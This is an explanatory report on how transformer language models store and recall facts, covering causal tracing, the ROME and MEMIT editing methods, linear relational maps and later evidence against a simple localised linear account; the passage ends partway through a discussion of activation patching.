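# Where linear, localised accounts of factual knowledge in transformers fail: multi-step reasoning, logic and computation over the prompt

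## How a transformer is thought to store and recall a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share the same design. Each layer adjusts a set of vectors and passes them to the next. The network learns many facts during training. For example, even a fairly small model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". No programmer entered this fact. The model stores it somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a table.

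Between 2020 and 2023, several groups in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, developed what this report calls the localised linear account of factual recall. In this account, a fact is stored in a few middle layers, a roughly linear map reads it out, and a small edit to the weights in those layers changes it. Research on the subject still starts from this account. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) describes one of its central papers as influential and builds on its methods. But the evidence for the account comes from single facts, where a subject and a relation have one right answer. The account has difficulty with questions that chain several facts, apply a logical rule or depend on something stated in the prompt, because these make different demands on the same mechanisms.

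### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits the prompt into nine tokens, breaking "Needle" in two: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same prompt, and its experiments centre on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers from a lookup table. Every layer then adds two things to the vector at every position, the output a of its attention heads and the output m of its MLP layer:

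x_new = x_old + a + m

The vector at each position is therefore a running sum of every layer's contributions, called the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares its directions to sliders, one for each property, which the attention heads and MLP layers adjust as the token passes through. After the last layer, a decoder turns the vector at the final token, "of", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and for this prompt "Seattle" gets 0.923.

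Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one by comparing vectors derived from the residual stream at the two positions. It then applies a linear transformation to the residual stream vector at each of these positions and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The weights depend on the input, so the same head can do different things on different prompts. In the example, the token "le" means little alone. Once heads in the first layers have brought in information from "Space" and "Need", the vector at "le" can represent the whole name.

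In a transformer of this type, no position receives information from a later one. The last token of the subject, "le", is therefore the first position where the full name is available, which is why it comes up so often in the literature. The vector at "le" also cannot depend on whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect.

MLP layers work on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of them that most later work adopted. An MLP layer (they use the older name, feed-forward layer) computes

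m = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where K and V are weight matrices and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K acts as a key. The better the incoming vector matches it, the more of the corresponding row of V, the value, goes into the output. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the training texts that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes" or texts about television shows.

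A layer's output combines hundreds of key-value pairs, which is evidence against reading "key-value memory" as one slot per fact. In the paper's measurements, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least about 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value in it.

### Three stages of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how these parts combine when a model completes a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested GPT-J and a 48-layer GPT-2, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their account has three stages.

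Recall begins with enrichment, in which the early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last subject token. To measure this, the team decoded the vector at intermediate layers as if it were the final layer's output, took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. The share of such tokens rose to nearly 50 percent in the upper layers. Zeroing the outputs of early MLP layers at that position, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88 percent on average, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

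Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last token. The evidence comes from attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero over a few neighbouring layers and measures the change in the probability of the answer. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the subject lowered that probability by 35 to 45 percent. This had its effect at earlier layers than blocking attention to the subject did.

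In the last step, extraction, attention heads at the final position in the middle and upper layers read the wanted attribute from the enriched subject vector. Knocking out attention from the last token to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top token. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject vector itself, so the heads were selecting it from many candidates. In the running example, "le" comes to hold Seattle along with much else about the tower, "of" comes to hold the information that the prompt calls for a city, and a head in the upper half of the stack combines the two.

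The figures support a typical pattern, but many prompts don't fit it. Nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts showed no extraction by attention, and MLP layers did some of the extraction in 31.3 percent of prompts. Geva and colleagues note that decoding an intermediate vector gives only an approximation, and that knockout can miss information that had already moved in an earlier layer.

The clearest example of this pattern comes from a Google DeepMind team's study of Pythia 2.8B, another open model. The team chose 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) the model recalled correctly. The first two layers gather the parts of the athlete's name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn that combination into a vector from which the sport is easy to read, and a few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, pass it on. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onward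 with a fixed linear classifier built from that one head's weights, accuracy fell from 100 to 98 percent. When they also removed attention from the lookup stage and stopped at layer 6, accuracy was still 85 percent. The team chose this task because it is narrow, and three possible answers are easier for a linear classifier to separate than the open range of cities or names.

Niwa and colleagues later studied facts that change over time, in four current models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts put a year first, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", so the subject's tokens can draw on the year. They do this in the early to middle layers, and the subject vector already leans towards the right club for that date. From the middle layers on, the last token also takes the year directly from the prompt. For most queries, the models use both routes. The three stages are still recognisable,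 but enrichment now depends on context and the model has to select among several stored answers.

### Causal tracing

Knockout removes a connection, while activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run to see how the output changes. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) pairs the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with a matching prompt about Bill Gates. If replacing the vectors at Merkel's name with those from the Gates run changes the answer from "German" to "English", the original vectors carried information needed for the answer. A variant of the method freezes the name's vector at one layer by copying it into all the layers above. In the paper's tests with this variant, the vector needed no further processing after layer 4.6 of 32 on average in Llama 3.1 8B, and after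 about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

The best-known form of activation patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every internal vector. For the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
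2. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens, here The, Space, Need and le. The noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of those vectors. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run the noise stays, but at one position and one layer the researcher puts the clean vector back and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run is the indirect effect of that vector.

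Repeating the third run for every position and layer yields a map, which for GPT-J is a nine-by-28 grid. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL knew. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to 8.5 percent. One of the two regions that stood out was at the last token in the late layers, as expected, because the model's answer has to pass through there. The other was at the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

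The team restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to find out which component was responsible. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. These numbers come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one MLP layer's output alone had a negligible effect. Even the original evidence was therefore for a band of layers rather than a single layer. When the team restored an early vector but held the MLP layers above it in their corrupted state, most of the benefit disappeared. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

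Some facts do not fit this pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows". The pattern also varies with architecture. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models and found it in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLP layers. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same two sites, early MLP and late attention, in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

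### Editing a fact: ROME and MEMIT

Causal tracing concerns activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes a prompt. To test whether the fact is stored in the MLP weights, Meng and colleagues changed those weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), is the founding example of locate-then-edit methods, which find the layers that hold a fact and alter them.

ROME edits the second weight matrix, W, of a single MLP layer. The input to W is a key vector k, the activation pattern that the first half of the layer produces for a subject. The output, the value Wk, is what the layer adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention heads.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the subject's key, k*, by averaging the activation at the last subject token over several short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches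 for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that position. A penalty in this search keeps the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is close to what they were.

What remains is to change W so that it sends k* to v* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys already in use, and let C = KKᵀ, a record of which directions those keys occupy. (Nobody knows the real list of keys, so the team estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.) Among all matrices Ŵ with Ŵk* = v*, ROME takes the one with the smallest total squared error on the old keys. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ for some vector Λ, and so

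Ŵ = W + Λuᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k* and Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (uᵀk*)

The added term is one column times one row, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key maps to itself before the edit, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then u = (1, 0) and Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The product Λuᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. But the edit also changes the output for another subject's key, (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.6 + 0.8) = (0, 1.4).

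The edit was not meant to make the second change. The size of that change depends on the overlap between the two keys. The dot product of (0.6, 0.8) with k* is 0.6, so the output moved by 0.6 times Λ. The output for a key at right angles to k*, such as (0, 1), does not change. In general, the output for a key k shifts by the fraction uᵀk / uᵀk* of the full correction. An edit of this type therefore affects other inputs according to how similar their keys are to the subject's, regardless of any logical connection to the edited fact.

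ROME worked well by the measures Meng and colleagues used. They built a set of 21,919 false statements called CounterFact and edited 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model rated the new answer above the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it rated the right answer higher 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. These measures don't test whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from the edited one.

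ROME edits one fact in one layer. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts and spreads them over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact it works out what the subject's vector should look like at the top of that range. It then goes up layer by layer, and each layer supplies a roughly equal part of the change. Within a layer the update is

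Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R the gap between the wanted and the present outputs, and C₀ stands for the old keys. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) sets out, the two methods share an objective and differ in how strictly they enforce the new fact: ROME demands an exact match, and MEMIT accepts the best compromise between old and new in the least-squares sense. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the MEMIT formula moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). What the compromise buys is scale. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had 96.7 percent of the new facts in place, whereas ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, managed 21.0.

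### Reading a fact out with a linear map

Tracing and editing concern where a fact is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what computation leads from the enriched subject vector to the answer. Let s be the vector at the last subject token in some middle layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the decoder gets the answer. Between the two lie many layers of attention and nonlinear functions. For a good number of relations, the team found, a much simpler formula does nearly the same job:

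o ≈ W_r s + b_r

The matrix W_r and the vector b_r belong to the relation r, say "plays the instrument", and are the same for every subject, whether Miles Davis or Cat Stevens. The name for such a map is a linear relational embedding, or LRE. (This W_r is a summary of what many layers do together. It does not exist anywhere in the model as a weight matrix, as ROME's W does.)

Hernandez and colleagues estimated W_r from the model's own behaviour. If F(s) is the true computation from s to o, its Jacobian J records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Near a known subject s₀, F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀), which has the form of the LRE with W_r = J and b_r = F(s₀) − Js₀. They averaged W_r and b_r over eight example subjects. They also multiplied W_r by a constant greater than one because the raw estimate was too small, which they attribute to the way transformers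 rescale vectors between layers.

They judged the result in two ways. An LRE is faithful if its top token matches the full model's for new subjects. It is causal if its inverse can be used to change the model's answer. For example, the inverse of W_r gives the change in s that should turn Miles Davis's trumpet into a guitar, and the LRE passes if the model answers "guitar" after that change. Success varies widely between relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder (2026) reports faithfulness ranging from near zero for a person's father to the maximum for a country's capital.

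### What the account commits itself to

Together, these findings amount to three claims. The first is that facts are localised in a small set of MLP layers, which supply them at the last subject token. The second is that read-out is linear, or close enough that one fixed map for each relation reproduces it. The third is that changing the association stored in those layers is enough to make the model behave as if the new fact were true.

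No single paper defends the whole localised linear account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) describes a "canonical picture" but cites a different set of works for each part of it. The parts also do not fit together perfectly. Meng and colleagues placed facts in the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues stressed the lower ones and found that attention heads also often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely predicts which layer is best to edit. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers and have a backup route through others.

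The original papers were also more careful than later summaries of them. Meng and colleagues state that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They add that their edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks. Hernandez and colleagues describe linear read-out as one strategy among others, and they list relations, such as a company's chief executive, that the model recalls but their linear maps capture poorly. The account's failures on harder questions therefore count mostly against others' use of this work as a general theory of models' knowledge, and much less against the experiments.

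### From one fact to two

The simplest multi-step questions join two facts. For example, to complete the prompt "The state that contains the city of the Space Needle is" with "Washington" by reasoning, a model has to get from the Space Needle to Seattle, and from Seattle to Washington. Each lookup is called a hop, and Seattle, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, is called the bridge entity. If the model writes "The Space Needle is in Seattle" before answering, it is using chain of thought, and the bridge entity becomes text that later tokens can attend to. If it answers at once, any reasoning has to happen within its layers, which is called latent reasoning.

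A correct answer alone does not prove that latent reasoning took place. "Space Needle" and "Washington" occur together in many texts, so a model may have memorised the pair and answered without using Seattle. To check this with activation patching, one can run the same prompt with the Willis Tower, which is in Chicago, and copy a vector from that run into the Space Needle run. If the answer changes to "Illinois", the vector carried information that determines the state. To test whether that information was the city, one can copy the same vector into a prompt that asks for the city's mayor and see whether the model names Chicago's mayor.

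The three-stage account describes a single hop, with the lookup in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. In the two-hop question, the second subject, Seattle, isn't named in the prompt. The model can look up Seattle's state only after the first hop has produced Seattle, and by then the computation has already passed through some of the layers.

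## Measurements of how linear recall is

The localised linear account should do best on single facts. Linear read-out is the easiest of its three claims to quantify, and several groups have done so. Their results range from near zero to above 90 percent, partly because relations differ and partly because the groups measured different things.

### Faithfulness across 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B on 47 relations with more than 10,000 examples. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, such as a company's headquarters or a person's mother, and the others cover common sense, language and social bias. For each relation, the team fitted an LRE and measured its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the model's. They compared only the first token of each answer. They tested only facts the model got right, so faithfulness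 measures how a model recalls facts rather than how much it knows.

In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60 percent for almost half of the relations and averaged 59 percent over all of them. A map without the part that depends on the subject gives the same answer every time, and averaged 17 percent. The linear account has exceptions even when only one fact is recalled. Faithfulness was lowest for relations such as a company's chief executive. GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly, but no linear method that the team tried matched it on more than 6 percent of them, whichever layer the method started from. The worst relations were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode linearly at one layer, and that it uses a nonlinear procedure over several layers instead.

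How well the map works also depends on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, it works from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then faithfulness drops sharply. The team guesses that later layers overwrite the vector's information about the subject with information for predicting the next word. Consistent with this, the drop disappeared in prompts where the answer came directly after the name.

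### Why some relations are more linear than others

Training data explains some of the spread. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and objects occur together in the training text of three models. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with how reliably its LRE could be used to change the model's answer. When a relation's pairs co-occurred more than about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, or 2,000 times in GPT-J's, its LRE consistently changed the answer almost every time. In the OLMo models, this held even early in training.

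Rohweder predicts faithfulness without using the relation. The method, called an entity lens, starts from the neutral prompt "X is known for". It takes eight entities of the same type as the subject, such as eight countries, and calculates how small changes in their vectors would change the model's next word. Applied to a new country, the lens ranks words by how strongly the model associates them with it. A relation's score is how high the model's actual answers rank. Across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with LRE faithfulness, where 1 would mean that both order the relations identically. The LRE is 87.5 percent faithful for countries' capitals, which usually rank high, but only 7.5 percent faithful for people's fathers, who rarely do.

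On this evidence, linearity depends largely on what the subject's vector already carries and less on the relation. However, this result is a correlation, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across seven models. In Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's vector with the model's own decoder worked better (0.79). The lens also mispredicts relations with very few or very many possible answers. A linear map does well on the gender of a name, which has only two options, even though people are not "known for" it. The father, mother and chief executive relations, which have hundreds of possible answers, are even less linear than the lens predicts.

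Rohweder also found faults in the dataset, which most of this research uses. When asked where people studied, the model gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people. This inflates faithfulness, because a map that always produced "University" would score 59 percent without any information about who studied where. Other subjects have ambiguous names, which makes it hard to tell which entity's facts a map is reading. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, it gave "machining" and "manufacturing", which fit computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools.

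In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that many maps were interchangeable. For example, the map fitted to find the gender associated with an occupation did better on personal characteristics than the map fitted for those characteristics. They concluded that the maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

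Rohweder got a compatible result by separating each LRE's constant from the term that depends on the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the capital-city LRE gave the correct capital for 12. Replacing its subject term with the one from the largest-city LRE still gave 12, while the constant alone gave none. The constant therefore steers the output towards the relation, and the subject term supplies fairly general information about the subject.

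If a map mostly finds the right kind of answer, it should also produce plausible answers for subjects that don't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented entities, such as which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to (one answer was Scorpius). The models made up answers instead of declining more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across 15 relations. They did not test whether the linear structure causes the made-up answers.

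### Why the studies disagree

The highest figures are for grammatical relations. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested the stricter claim that the answer is just a matrix times the subject's vector, with no constant added. In GPT-J, this purely linear map was 90 percent faithful on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and the usual LRE was 95 percent faithful. On other relations, the figures were 40 and 61 percent. First-token scoring may raise the word-form figures, because an inflected word often begins with the same token as its base form. This is probably why Christ and colleagues found that a map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives. But Xia and Kalita show many cases where the linear map yields the full derived form.

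In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested whole sentences. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to a few allowed answers, such as "past", "present" and "future" for a sentence's tense. The probe received only the vector for the sentence, without the question. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the match between its top answer and the model's scored above 0.9 out of 1 for tense and for truthfulness. For the language of the sentence, it scored 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. LREs came close to the probe only on truthfulness, but they needed a different prompt, which makes the comparison less reliable.

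This work tests a definition from *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024). *All or None* proves that, under suitable conditions, a linear property of this type holds either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none. Under those conditions, whether a model has the linear property depends on the probabilities it has learned to predict, not on its particular weights.

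In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) returned to facts about named entities. For each relation, they trained a probe at every layer to map the vector at the last subject token to the output embedding of the answer, which is the fixed vector that the decoder compares with the final layer's output to score that token. They then tested the probes on new subjects. On T-REx, a set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probe at the best layer ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 percent of cases across three models. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14 to 18 percent. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way up the stack, much later than the layers where GPT-J's LREs work best for sports. There was a weaker signal before the first layer, perhaps because a surname alone can hint at someone's nationality or language.

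These numbers are hard to compare, because the set-ups have little in common:

| Study | What the map must produce | Examples per relation | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | The model's own first answer token, from the whole vocabulary | 8 | Chosen for each relation |
| Xia and Kalita | The same | 8 | Best of layers 3 to 9 |
| Valer and colleagues | The model's probabilities for 2 to 20 allowed answers | Thousands of sentences | Middle layer, then all layers |
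| Ravfogel and colleagues | The output embedding of the correct answer's first token | 80 percent of the subjects | Best of all layers |

Changing only the target that the maps are scored against can change the result considerably. Christ and colleagues used the same setup as Hernandez and colleagues (GPT-J, 47 relations and eight examples for each), but scored the maps against the true answer instead of the model's own. The average was 41 percent instead of 59. Lu and colleagues measured how much a map turns the subject's vector towards the answer's, a score that gives credit for near misses. The relation between companies and their chief executives, which scores very low on faithfulness, scores 0.62 on this scale, and the relation between landmarks and their countries scores 0.94.

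The number of examples matters because a vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, and eight examples leave most of a map between such vectors undetermined. Hernandez and colleagues instead computed the map from the model's derivatives, and found that ordinary regression on the same eight examples did worse. Ravfogel and colleagues credit their larger training sets, and a training objective that ignores the length of the vectors, for finding linear structure where the earlier work had not. However, more training has a drawback, because results can reflect the probe's design rather than the model, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists among the known problems of probing.

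### Three meanings of "linear"

Summaries of this research often merge three claims that each need separate evidence: that an attribute can be decoded linearly from a model's vectors, that the model itself decodes it linearly, and that a linear change to a vector alters the model's answer.

Trained probes test whether information can be decoded. A good score shows that the information is present in a usable form, but the score may come from something that merely correlates with the attribute, and later layers may never use the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in its review of the field. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer in 2 percent of cases. An LRE applied to the last mention of the subject,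 England in this example, ranked the true answer first in 54 percent. The fact was often linearly decodable even though the model's answer came from the prompt.

LREs are better evidence about the model's own decoding because they are computed from its derivatives, not trained on the answers. But a map can match the output of a computation without resembling its steps. In a small one-layer transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on random facts, each subject's vector was close to a sum of its attributes, and a linear map could recover every attribute. The model itself selected among them with a nonlinear MLP layer that responded to the relation. When the team froze the trained model and gave it new subject vectors that encoded different facts, it recalled many of those facts, so the layer had learned to select attributes rather than memorise answers. For full-sized language models,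 they show only that the attributes are decodable.

To test whether their maps could change the model's answers, Hernandez and colleagues intervened on GPT-J by using the maps in reverse. The model gave the intended new answer in 81 percent of cases on average. For almost all relations, this success rate was higher than the map's faithfulness, so a map can be good enough to steer the model even if it reproduces the model's answers poorly.

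Researchers can also decode a fact accurately from a model's vectors but fail to change the model's answer by shifting those vectors. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied membership relations, such as Tokyo being part of Japan. In Qwen3 14B, they could decode the group an organism belongs to with 80 percent accuracy, but shifting the vector along the same directions made the new group more likely than the old one in only 12 percent of cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifts did so in 56 percent of cases on average across all five subject areas, against 0.1 percent for random shifts of the same size. The new group became the model's top choice in only 31 percent of cases. Decoding accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what will change an answer, although the model may still use the information, since the team may have found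 the wrong directions.

### Answers that depend on several inputs

All of these maps take one vector as input, with the question held fixed. An answer can be linear in each of two inputs when the other is held fixed, but not linear in the two together. Suppose a prompt contains two statements, x and y, each true (1) or false (0), and the answer is 1 if exactly one is true and 0 otherwise. When y is 0 the answer is x, and when y is 1 it is 1 − x, so a linear map fits each case exactly. But no single map ax + by + c fits all four combinations. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, as do its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the right answers add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

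The same applies to an LRE, because each relation has its own map. The measurement doesn't cover how the model gets from the words of the question to the right read-out, and the nonlinear computation may happen there. The relation is also harder to find in any one place. Popovič and Färber trained probes to tell which of five relations a prompt expressed. The probes were right about 90 percent of the time when they used the separate outputs of attention heads just before the answer, and about 60 percent of the time when they used the sum of what those heads had taken from the subject's last token alone.

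For chained facts there is a further problem. If one linear map leads from the Space Needle to Seattle and another from Seattle to Washington, applying both gives

W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again a single map of the same form. A researcher who fitted a map directly from landmarks to states might get an excellent score, but the score would be the same whether the model had gone through the city or memorised the pair. Good maps for the separate hops don't settle the matter either. An LRE starts from a vector in the middle layers and ends with one at the final layer, where no layers remain for a second lookup.

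## Tests of whether facts sit where they seem to

Experiments since ROME cast doubt on two inferences used to argue for localisation. Causal tracing shows that restoring certain MLP layers recovers a fact, so researchers infer that those layers store it, and then that those layers are the ones to edit. ROME's success seems to confirm both inferences, but edits also succeed in layers that tracing doesn't identify, and removing a component that contributes to an answer can leave the answer almost unchanged.

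### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for individual facts, where Meng and colleagues had used averages over many facts. They traced 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For many facts, restoration had its strongest effect well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

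The team then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. They put tracing on a similar scale, as the share of the lost probability that restoring a layer recovers.

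If facts sit where tracing finds them, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and both together explained 94.8 percent.

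Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves tracing little to predict. But the team also tried four other editing tasks, illustrated here with a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid:

- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it would give if noise corrupted the university's name.
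- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises it.
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even though noise corrupts the name, which is the closest match to what tracing does.

They ran each task, and the original one, with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning (ordinary further training, here limited to one layer or five). The choice of layer now explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing had its clearest positive relationship with edit success when fine-tuning was used on the fact-forcing task. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

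Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where a model's vectors carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where an edit would best change what the model says. They suggest a possible explanation, which they did not test, that an edit in one layer can override what several others add to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

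They also defend tracing as a way to study where information travels. Tracing identified the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* supports this for two newer models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Edits worked best at the last subject token and much less well at positions after the subject. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so the researchers chose layers by trying them out.

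Tracing is less reliable at identifying a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced "Seattle" to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but the weights are the same whatever the wording, so a result that changes with the wording can't be the place where a fact is stored. Rules show a similar spread. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a rule's formula and its description in words peaked in earlier layers than specific instances of the rule.

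Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, does so for six models and finds that the effect peaks at layer 4 in Llama 3.1 8B and is spread much more broadly in OLMo2. The newer results fit the 2023 finding but are narrower than the original experiment, which related tracing to editing for hundreds of individual facts.

### Dormant pathways

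Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism that would explain why edits work in the "wrong" layers. They studied a finer form of activation patching, which replaces a vector's component along one direction d and leaves the rest alone. To patch from a prompt with activation x′ into one with activation x, the researcher computes

x_new = x + (dᵀx′ − dᵀx) d

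Here x is the hidden activation inside an MLP layer, which the matrix W maps to the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, x has 3,072 entries and the output has 768, so W sends at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero. A direction among these is disconnected, meaning that its value may differ between two prompts but can't affect the answer. Another direction may be dormant, meaning that it would change the answer if it were active but has the same value in both prompts.

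Suppose the activation has just two entries, the first disconnected and the second dormant. The Colosseum prompt gives (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower prompt gives (−1, 0). Patching either entry alone doesn't change the output. But the projections of the two activations onto the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2 differ by √2, so patching along d from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt adds (1, 1), giving (0, 1). The dormant entry is now active, although it was zero in both original runs. If it pushes the answer towards "Rome", the patch seems to show where the model represents the city, but it has actually created a signal that the model wasn't using.

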